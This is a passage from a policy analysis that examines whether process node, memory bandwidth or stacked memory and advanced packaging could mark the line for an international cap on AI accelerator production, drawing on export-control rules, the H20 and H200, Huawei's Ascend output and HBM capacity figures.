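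TSMC made the A100, which officials seem to have used to set the first US threshold, on a process without EUV. Huawei's Ascend line is the most important current example of accelerators made without EUV. US and Dutch restrictions prevent SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from buying EUV machines, so it makes 7 nm chips with DUV. The Ascend 910C combines two dies in one package and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore about 12,500, or 79 percent of an H100's.

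Huawei has also used dies from TSMC, so its production figures may not reflect domestic manufacturing alone. Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all models in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. But IEEE ComSoc notes that the projections include dies in inventory. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites an estimate by the Washington think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies.

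JP Morgan's estimate is more useful here, because it covers only dies from Chinese fabs. The bank expected Huawei to receive 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from them in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Suppose that all the 2026 dies went into 910Cs and that 75 percent of the packages worked, the rate CSIS heard from industry sources:

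825,000 / 2 × 0.75 × 0.79 ≈ 244,000 H100-equivalents

An EUV threshold would exempt all of these and nearly all of China's domestic production. It would cover the fabs that make NVIDIA's chips, so the United States would have little reason to accept it.

Working without EUV does put SMIC at a disadvantage. Its 7 nm process yields far fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents. JP Morgan also estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three for similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Multiple patterning can't explain that whole gap, since TSMC's first 7 nm process relied on it too.

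Wafer capacity no longer seems to be the main limit on Ascend production. A wafer fits about 75 dies of 700 square millimetres. Even if only 30 percent worked, making 825,000 good dies would take about 37,000 wafers a year, or roughly 3,000 a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as NVIDIA this year, but identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the near-term constraint.

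Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is following SMIC in starting 7 nm production and aims for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TrendForce reports that SMIC is working on a process that some describe as "5-nanometer-like".

China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Until then, better DUV patterning is China's main way to make more advanced chips, and US officials have tried to obstruct it. The January 2025 rule that corrected the memory definition also restricted equipment and software for improving the resolution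 and alignment of existing DUV machines.

### Who uses the finest wafers

Accelerators take up much more of leading-edge chip production than they did in 2022, when data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These shares are of wafers, not chips, and they include the processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators. They also exclude TSMC's other nodes, such as its 5 nm class, which brought in 36 percent of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 25 percent for the 3 nm class, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend*.

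Revenue figures for the whole company support the same conclusion but are less precise. SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC* reports that smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue has fallen from 46 to 29 percent, while the share of "high-performance computing" has risen from 36 to 58 percent. That category includes PC and server processors, so it overstates the share of accelerators.

If AI takes 86 percent of 3 nm production in 2027, a cap on 3 nm wafers would mostly apply to AI. However, AI's share is rising partly because phone makers are moving to 2 nm, and AMD is already using 2 nm for accelerators. Extending the cap to 2 nm to cover those accelerators would therefore cover phone chips again.

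A cap on total 3 nm production would badly hurt other industries because AI companies can outbid them. TSMC already gives AI customers priority over makers of consumer electronics. Suppose it produces 100 units of 3 nm wafers, of which AI uses 60, and governments want to cut AI's use to 30. If AI customers keep their priority, governments would have to cap the total at 30, which leaves nothing for phones or PCs. A cap of 60 could have no effect on AI. In 2026, phones alone account for about 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, according to Chiam and colleagues. At 600 processors per wafer, that is enough for about 260 million phones before losses.

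Governments could avoid this by setting a separate quota for AI wafers. But they would then need to know which wafers are for AI, and they can't determine that from the process node.

### The US foundry rule

The United States already uses process node as a first filter, in a January 2025 rule known as the foundry due diligence rule. The rule came after Sophgo, a Chinese design company, ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC, pretending they were for its own products, and passed the dies to Huawei, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026).

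A fab like TSMC can't easily work out a chip's performance from the design file, and its contract may forbid it to look. Earlier guidance treated more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM as a warning sign, but the Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance thresholds. A customer could also order dies just below the limit and have another company combine them in one package. The Bureau therefore turned to the node, which the fab knows immediately, and the number of transistors in the finished package, because both are harder to misrepresent.

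Under the rule, a fab or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption does not apply if the designer is on an approved list or has temporary authorisation, or if the packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager can be the fab itself, working outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

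That schedule is a small example of a line whose revisions are set in advance. But it allows an increase of only a third by 2029, less than the average yearly growth in the TPP of NVIDIA's best chip.

The rule estimates the count by multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. With commonly published densities, a single die reaches 30 billion at these sizes:

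| Process | Transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm | About 29 million | 1,030 mm² |
| TSMC 7 nm | About 91 million | 330 mm² |
| TSMC 3 nm | Roughly 200 million | 150 mm² |

A lithography machine can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, so an ordinary single die at 16 nm never reaches the transistor limit, but it can still be a capable accelerator. The American company Groq's first chip, which runs language models, was made on a 14 nm process and has about 27 billion transistors and no HBM. It performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000, above the US threshold of 4,800. The transistor test would remove the presumption for such a chip, although the chip would still need a licence for export to China.

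The rule also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Harithas and Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, point out that a fab could be unable to export even a slow 16 nm chip because no acceptable party could vouch for it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked the government to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, or at least those without HBM or an equivalent. It also asked officials not to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only help the fab process the wafer evenly. The official estimate seems to include them because it depends on area.

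The Association's objection about timing matters for treaty inspections. A fab must have the packager's confirmation before it ships a wafer, but the chip isn't finished at that point, so the packager can only confirm the plan.

### The rule's present status

The rule remains in force, with changes. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for the approved list from 13 April to 31 December. In August the House committee's chairman warned that the rule's legal basis was unclear, because the worldwide licence requirement behind it had first appeared in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. As far as the committee knew, fabs had followed the rule anyway.

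The November 2026 revision keeps the presumption but narrows the ways to overcome it. Designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with parent companies there, can no longer rely on a transistor count from a fab or packager. The Korean journalist 이형두 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering through front companies in Southeast Asia.

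TSMC responded by halting the affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28 and 40 nm processes if their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. For these customers, process node is now very close to a real threshold. A production cap at the same node would similarly limit the parties' own phone and car industries.

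### How far node can narrow the search

Process node is still a good way to decide which factories inspectors should visit. A plant that makes only chips at 28 nm or coarser can't produce a competitive accelerator, and checking which processes a plant runs is much easier than checking every design. The locations of EUV machines would show where most of the fastest chips could be made, though inspectors would also have to watch DUV fabs like SMIC's.

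Even 28 nm doesn't provide a physical guarantee like the one for uranium below about 5 percent enrichment. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm accelerator that entered service in 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 736. About 22 of them would match an H100's peak speed, but they would use roughly nine times as much silicon and have far too little memory bandwidth for today's language models. Chips like this TPU may be why Scher and colleagues start their broad class of advanced chips at 28 nm. A 28 nm cutoff would also become less selective as makers of cars and appliances move to finer nodes.

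After the first filter, inspectors would still have to sort through most modern phone, PC and server chips. A transistor-count threshold would remove phone processors, but not Apple's M3 Max laptop chip, which has 92 billion transistors to the H100's 80 billion. The US rule avoids this problem by letting fabs accept approved designers' descriptions of their own chips, and both Apple and NVIDIA are approved. A production cap couldn't rely on designers' descriptions, because NVIDIA would be the first company it had to limit.

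## Whether memory bandwidth separates training chips from inference chips

Phone chips and AI accelerators use the same process nodes, so negotiators might try to distinguish finished chips by what they do well. Memory bandwidth seems promising because it affects training and inference differently. A bandwidth limit that slowed the training of new models but still let people run existing ones would work roughly as the 20 percent enrichment line does for reactor fuel.

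### Operations per byte

Whether arithmetic or memory sets a chip's pace depends on how many operations a task needs for each byte the chip reads. The dividing point is the chip's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. For the H100, NVIDIA's 16-bit figures without sparsity give

989 trillion / 3.35 trillion = 295 operations per byte.

The H20, the slower version that NVIDIA designed for China, has a very different balance. Engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group list it at 148 trillion operations and 4 trillion bytes per second in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Together with SGLang* (2025). A retailer's listing in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* has the same figures. The result is

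148 trillion / 4 trillion = 37 operations per byte.

A task that needs 100 operations per byte would keep the H20's arithmetic units fully busy but leave the H100's idle about two thirds of the time.

The ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth has been rising on NVIDIA's main accelerators. The A100's was about 153. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a wider range of tasks on newer chips.

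### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and it must finish each token before starting the next.

The earlier example model, with 70 billion one-byte parameters, needs 140 billion operations per fragment, or 280 trillion for a prompt of 2,000 fragments. On an H200, those operations take 0.14 seconds at the chip's peak 8-bit rate. The chip's memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the parameters once takes only 0.015 seconds. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of this phase.

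To write the answer, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes again for every fragment:

4,800 / 70 ≈ 69 fragments per second.

Total output rises when each read of the parameters serves several users. The table gives the highest possible output for the same model, in tokens per second.

| Users at once | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| 32 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| 64 | 2,100 | 3,100 | 4,400 |
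| 256 | 2,100 | 12,300 | 14,100 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295, which equal their operations per byte. Up to about 44 users, the H20 produces more text than the H100, though its arithmetic is less than a sixth as fast.

These totals are too high for large groups, because the chip also has to store and reread each user's conversation. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 2,000 fragments takes up about a third of a gigabyte at 8 bits per number. After loading the model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 30 such conversations, and an H20 has 26, enough for nearly 80. Operators get around this memory limit by spreading a model over several chips.

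Ant Group's measurements show the H20 running out of arithmetic capacity in practice. Zhang and colleagues spread the much larger DeepSeek-R1 model over 16 chips. Each chip produced 43 fragments per second when it served one user, 675 when it served 32, and only 714 when it served 48.

The difference between prefill and decode can narrow. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that prefill depends more on memory when prompts are very short or very long. *FengHuang* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that use only part of their parameters for each fragment, but still estimates that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill in the Qwen3 model.

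### Why a bandwidth cap would mostly slow inference

A cap on memory bandwidth would restrict the largest training runs less than most other AI work, even though Scher and colleagues use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to recognise AI accelerators. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, resembles prefill because the chip processes thousands of fragments each time it reads the parameters.

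If a treaty limited the H100's memory bandwidth to 2 terabytes per second, the chip's dividing point would rise from 295 to about 495 operations per byte. Pre-training should hardly slow down, but a single user's answers would arrive 40 percent more slowly. If the treaty instead limited the chip's arithmetic speed to the H20's level, pre-training would take almost seven times as long, while the single user would notice little difference except a longer wait for the first word.

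Performance per dollar of rental supports this. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the H20, at $1.85 an hour, with the H800 (an H100 with slower links), at $5.28. For each dollar, the H20 generated 2.72 times as much text as the H800, while the H800 processed 3.12 times as much in training. The tests used models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

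A bandwidth cap is therefore a poor tool for governments that mainly want to prevent the training of more capable models. It would be more useful to governments worried about how many copies of a model can run at once and how fast.

### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for export rules that ignored memory, so it could raise the memory from the H100's 80 gigabytes to 96. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of NVIDIA's new chips for China would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20's memory bandwidth is 19 percent higher than the H100's, which would suggest about the same speedup. But the H100 would be faster when each chip serves many users.

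NVIDIA's L20, another chip for China from the same period, has 81 percent of the H20's 16-bit speed but only 22 percent of its memory bandwidth, because it uses cheaper graphics memory.

By early 2025, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had outstanding orders for about 1.3 million H20 chips, worth over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The paper argued that officials had written the thresholds when inference played only a small part in developing advanced models. Since then, developers had begun to use inference to create training data and to let models reason at length before answering.

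IFP suggested two ways to close the gap. The government could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that is already export-controlled, or it could add a memory bandwidth threshold alongside those for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. A numerical threshold would be easier to update.

It also thought the orders probably broke an existing ban on exporting chips for Chinese supercomputers. To stay below the ban's size limit, the buyers would have needed around 500 separate data centres with fewer than about 2,700 H20s each. It inferred this from the size of the orders and Tencent's published reports, but it is hard to see why companies would divide their chips that way.

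On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

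NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments. NVIDIA (2025) later reported a charge of $4.5 billion, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20s.

The requirement set its threshold at one chip's specifications, as the 2022 rule had done with the A100, but the government approved sales of the chip again that August. Twenty former national security officials and experts called it "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" in an open letter, The Decoder reports.

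In January 2026, officials included a bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second in the conditions for selling the H200 to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, but its bandwidth is only 20 percent higher. Allowing H200 sales therefore helped Chinese pre-training much more than it increased the speed at which a chip can answer one user. IAPS describes the limits on bandwidth and processing power as proxies for a chip's ability to train advanced models. Bandwidth does help with large models, but it usually matters less than processing power for pre-training.

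NVIDIA has since stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

The H20s already in China are still useful. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares an H20 with extra memory to NVIDIA's newer B300. At the number formats used in the test, the B300 has about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed and 1.67 times the bandwidth, but it produced text for a single user only 1.42 times as fast. The engineers had tuned their software for the H20 and took the B300's speed from another report, so the comparison may overstate the H20's relative performance. Still, software tuning could hardly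 make up for a 45-fold difference if arithmetic were the main limit.

### Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of speed

Training and inference have become harder to separate because a growing part of training consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a checker or another model scores them. The training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the updated model generates the next set. Developers use this method to teach models to reason through long problems.

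Generating the attempts often takes most of the time in each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent. In the paper's own tests, generation took 49 percent with fairly short answers and 58 percent with longer ones. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters.

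In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the share of reinforcement learning time spent on generation varied widely between stages. In the short first stage, it was 37 percent for the smaller model and 23 percent for the larger one. In the main stage, where the models wrote much longer answers, it was 81 percent for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger one. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, and all the project's other training used 327, excluding the original pre-training of the existing models the team started with.

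These are shares of time, not of operations, and the chips aren't fully busy throughout. In one step that *EfficientRollout* examined, 99 percent of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Bandwidth matters most near the end of such a step, when each chip has only a few answers left to generate. *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies limited HBM bandwidth as the main constraint on generation.

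A rough calculation shows what the two kinds of cap would do to reinforcement learning. Suppose generation takes 70 percent of the time on H100s and depends only on bandwidth, while the remaining 30 percent depends only on arithmetic. Moving the work to the same number of H20s would change the total time by a factor of

0.7 × 3.35 / 4 + 0.3 × 989 / 148 ≈ 2.6.

Keeping the H100s but halving their bandwidth would give

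0.7 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.7.

Pre-training would take 6.7 times as long on the H20s and about the same time on the H100s with half the bandwidth. A cap on either compute or bandwidth would therefore slow reinforcement learning, but a bandwidth cap would slow only that part of training.

A developer with both kinds of chip can do reinforcement learning faster. Yan and colleagues generated text on 24 H20s and adjusted the parameters on 24 H800s. Using 32 H800s or 88 H20s for everything took about 1.5 to 2.7 times as long, at a similar rental cost. If a treaty exempted chips like the H20 because they were meant for inference, developers could use them for much of their reinforcement learning and save their capped chips for the rest.

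### Chips for one phase of inference

Because prefill and decode need different hardware, operators often run them on separate servers. Chip designers have also started to make specialised chips, and a threshold based on memory bandwidth would miss some of them.

In September 2025, NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a chip designed for prefill, the phase of inference in which a model reads its prompt, when prompts are long. It has 128 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of HBM, and a bandwidth of roughly 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth of the standard Rubin's. NVIDIA advertises up to 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Even if that figure assumes sparsity, the chip's TPP would be at least 60,000, nearly four times the H100's. A threshold set at the H20's bandwidth would exclude Rubin CPX, although prefill is the phase of inference that most resembles training.

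The January 2026 limit counts only the bandwidth of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary computer memory, so it misses the bandwidth of on-chip memory. Groq's first chip stores its data in 230 megabytes of SRAM, a fast type of memory on the logic die itself. It can read this memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times the H100's bandwidth, but its bandwidth would count as zero under the limit. Counting SRAM could put ordinary server processors over the limit, because they also have large amounts of it and read it at several terabytes per second.

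This gap is less serious because on-chip memory has a tiny capacity. Storing a 70-gigabyte model would take about 300 of Groq's chips. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both Groq's chips and Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, and that both companies had to add external memory. The approach still has commercial value, and NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025.

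High-bandwidth flash, a type of memory under development, might separate inference from training more reliably. It stacks the flash memory used in phones and solid-state drives in much the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes, over ten times as much as an HBM stack with the same read speed.

Rewriting flash memory too often wears it out. This matters little for running a finished model, whose parameters stay the same, but training changes the parameters after every step. A chip that kept its parameters in flash and had very little other memory could run a large model but would be badly suited to training one. It would also be poor at generating text for reinforcement learning, which needs the new parameters after each update.

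However, Ma and Patterson expect such systems to also need ordinary DRAM for users' conversations and other data that changes often. Negotiators would have to keep that memory too small for serious training, even though users want longer conversations, which require more of it.

### How long a bandwidth line could last

Bandwidth has one advantage over TPP in exempting ordinary electronics. The RTX 5090 gaming card has a higher TPP than the A100 but a lower memory bandwidth, at 1,792 gigabytes per second compared with 2,039. A threshold of 3,000 gigabytes per second would cover the H100, H20, H200 and Rubin and exclude every current gaming card, but it would also exclude the A100.

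The bandwidth of NVIDIA's top gaming card was 936 gigabytes per second in 2020 and has since grown by about 16 percent a year. At that rate, gaming cards would reach 3,000 gigabytes per second around 2028. The bandwidth of NVIDIA's best accelerators has grown by about 45 percent a year since the A100, so negotiators could raise the line to keep gaming cards below it and still cover new accelerators, but each increase would exempt more of the older accelerators.

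Meanwhile, software improvements would weaken the line. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the data the H200 has to read and raise the single-user limit in the earlier example from 69 to about 137 fragments per second. Operators can also have a small model draft several fragments and let the large model check them together. When Zhang and colleagues drafted three at a time, the large model produced about three fragments for each reading of its parameters. The checking takes extra arithmetic, but a chip serving few users has plenty of arithmetic capacity to spare.

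Replacing today's language models with diffusion models could have a larger effect. Diffusion models produce a whole passage at once and then refine it repeatedly. They need more arithmetic but not more bandwidth, according to Ma and Patterson, so bandwidth would no longer limit inference in the same way.

For the next few years, a bandwidth line could separate chips that generate text quickly from those better suited to pre-training or reading prompts. But reinforcement learning and ordinary chatbots both depend on generating text, so the line couldn't separate permitted work from prohibited work. A production cap could instead count any chip that exceeded either a TPP limit or a bandwidth limit. This would cover both Rubin CPX and the H20, but the TPP limit would again cover the fastest gaming cards unless negotiators set it above those cards' TPP.

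## Whether stacked memory and advanced packaging mark a line in the factory

A bandwidth limit applies to finished chips. Negotiators could instead count accelerators during production, at two steps that makers of phones, PCs and gaming cards mostly skip. Memory companies stack dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging plants then join the stacks to a logic die. A cap at either step would not limit how many wafers fabs could make for ordinary electronics.

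### From memory wafer to stack

HBM starts out much like the DRAM in phones and PCs. The maker etches thousands of tiny holes into each die and fills them with copper, so signals can pass straight through the silicon. It then grinds down the back of the wafer. An and Zhao (2026), of the equipment company Applied Materials, write in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* that HBM dies are about 1/25 as thick as conventional memory dies, which makes them easy to bend.

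The maker cuts the wafer into dies and stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, with tiny solder bumps between the layers. SK hynix melts the bumps and then injects a liquid that fills the gaps and hardens. The main alternative is to place a film between the dies and press them together with heat. The maker tests each stack before shipping it, because one bad stack can ruin an expensive package.

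One bit of HBM3E, the generation of stacked memory before the newest, takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DDR5 memory, according to a Micron figure in Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*.

In return, HBM moves far more data for its size. US export rules already control memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The table applies that measure to the HBM bandwidths in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) and to the graphics memory on NVIDIA's top gaming card.

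| Memory | Bandwidth, GB/s | Area, mm² | GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GDDR7 chip on an RTX 5090 | 112 | 168 | 0.7 |
| One HBM2E stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| One HBM3E stack | 1,024 | 121 | 8.5 |
| One HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 141 | 14.5 |

Even HBM2E, from about 2020, is six times as dense as current graphics memory. No comparable gap separates the logic dies of accelerators from those of gaming cards.

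### Joining memory to logic

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, compared with 32 on a typical graphics memory chip. An ordinary package can't fit that many wires into the space, so most accelerators use an interposer.

TSMC says its version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), has been in production since 2012. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, the plant bonds the dies side by side onto a wafer of interposers, then thins that wafer from below to expose its vertical connections. Next it adds larger solder bumps, cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts them on package bases.

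An inspector learns more about a chip's purpose at the packaging stage than in the fab. A 3 nm wafer could be for almost any modern product, but a large logic die surrounded by HBM stacks is very likely an accelerator.

### Makers and capacity

SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) reports that Micron will be able to process about 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Micron's HBM plants are in Taiwan and Singapore. *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix is preparing to expand its plant in Cheongju, South Korea, which could add more than 20,000 wafers a month at full operation.

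TSMC dominates interposer packaging but doesn't publish its capacity. Estimates for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 130,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 and forecasts 260,000 by 2028. Customers who can't get enough are turning to other packaging companies, such as Amkor. This makes packaging harder to count than HBM, which still comes from three companies.

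### Who buys the output

If HBM or interposers went into many ordinary products, a cap on them would have the same problem as a cap on 3 nm wafers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has the best available test. It covers the accelerators of four American designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) and estimates their share of each component in 2025:

| Component | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|
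| HBM, by value | About 90 percent |
| TSMC's interposer packaging | About 87 percent |
| Logic wafers at 3 to 5 nm | About 10 percent |

Epoch AI separately estimates the packaging share at above 90 percent and the logic share at 12 percent. The logic share has probably risen a good deal in 2026, as accelerators have moved to 3 nm.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the remaining HBM and packaging includes not just civilian electronics but also accelerators from designers it doesn't track, such as Huawei and Microsoft, along with Chinese stockpiles, unused capacity and errors in the estimates. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were taking 97 percent of HBM, but some of their accelerators are used for scientific work. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, has about 44,000 of AMD's.

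The other users make fairly specialised products. HBM goes into the processors in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer and into some router chips, where it holds data waiting to be sent. AMD sells programmable chips with HBM that customers can reconfigure for jobs such as radar processing, and Intel's Xeon Max server processor has 64 gigabytes of it. *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* (Nenni, 2025) lists scientific computing and networking among the uses of TSMC's packaging, and some of the chips made for those uses contain no HBM.

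A treaty could allow a few percent of HBM production to go to other products that use it, such as router chips and server processors. Designers would try to pass accelerators off as these products, but officials would have far fewer chips to examine than if they had to sort everything made at 3 nm.

A cap on HBM could even help buyers of phones and PCs. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take 22 percent of the three big makers' memory wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9 percent of the bits. Suppose a cap halved HBM production and the makers, after converting their lines, used the spare wafers for ordinary memory. Output of ordinary memory would rise by

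(78 + 11) / 78 − 1 ≈ 14 percent.

A cap on 3 nm wafers would do the opposite.

### Consumer products with the same packaging

Some gaming cards have used HBM. AMD put it on an interposer in the Radeon R9 Fury X in 2015 and used it again in the Radeon VII in 2019, then went back to cheaper graphics memory. So the current division between consumer chips and accelerators depends partly on price.

HBM's price should keep it out of consumer products for now. SK hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its capacity was effectively sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). But Samsung has been developing stacked memory for phones, with the first products planned for around 2028. This memory would be much slower than HBM, so a density threshold might still exclude it, but a rule against all stacked memory would cover it.

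"Advanced packaging" is too broad a term for a treaty because it also covers consumer chips. Intel's Arrow Lake PC processors consist of several dies on a silicon base, which is a kind of interposer. Apple uses a different TSMC packaging technique for its phone processors, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that NVIDIA and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced production and packaging resources. A cap would have to be limited to packages that contain HBM.

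The line also couldn't depend on CoWoS or the silicon interposer, because manufacturers have alternatives. TSMC sells a variant of CoWoS with an interposer made of thin wiring layers instead of silicon, and Intel connects dies with small silicon bridges inside the package base. The Taiwanese packaging company ASE offers a technique with about 50 times the connection density of conventional packaging, according to TrendForce. TSMC is also hurrying to develop a successor to CoWoS that uses panels instead of wafers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*), so a count of packaging wafers would become outdated too.

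### Accelerators without HBM

A company that couldn't get HBM would have several substitutes, and a cap would give it a much stronger reason to use them.

Graphics memory is the easiest alternative to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and works in an ordinary package. But a single HBM4 stack has more bandwidth than all 16 memory chips on an RTX 5090 combined, and it can hold 48 gigabytes, compared with the card's 32. NVIDIA's Rubin CPX has nearly four times the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it wouldn't count toward a cap on HBM because it uses graphics memory. This is a serious gap because low bandwidth hinders pre-training less than it hinders running chatbots.

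Chips with large on-chip memory can do without HBM and an interposer, but they use a lot of silicon. The American company Cerebras makes each of its WSE-3 processors from a whole wafer, and developers have trained language models on its systems. A WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, while the 60 or so H100 dies that fit on a wafer would come with 4,800 gigabytes of HBM if they all worked. The small capacity is a handicap, but it doesn't rule out large models, because Cerebras can keep a model's parameters in separate memory units and stream them in during training.

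HBM may also become usable without an interposer. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, said in December 2025 that it had nearly finished a version of HBM4 with 512 data connections instead of 2,048. Having fewer connections would let the stack sit on an ordinary package base, and running each one four times as fast would keep the bandwidth the same. If this succeeds, counting HBM would still catch some of the best accelerators that counting interposers would miss.

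### Stacks, gigabytes or chips

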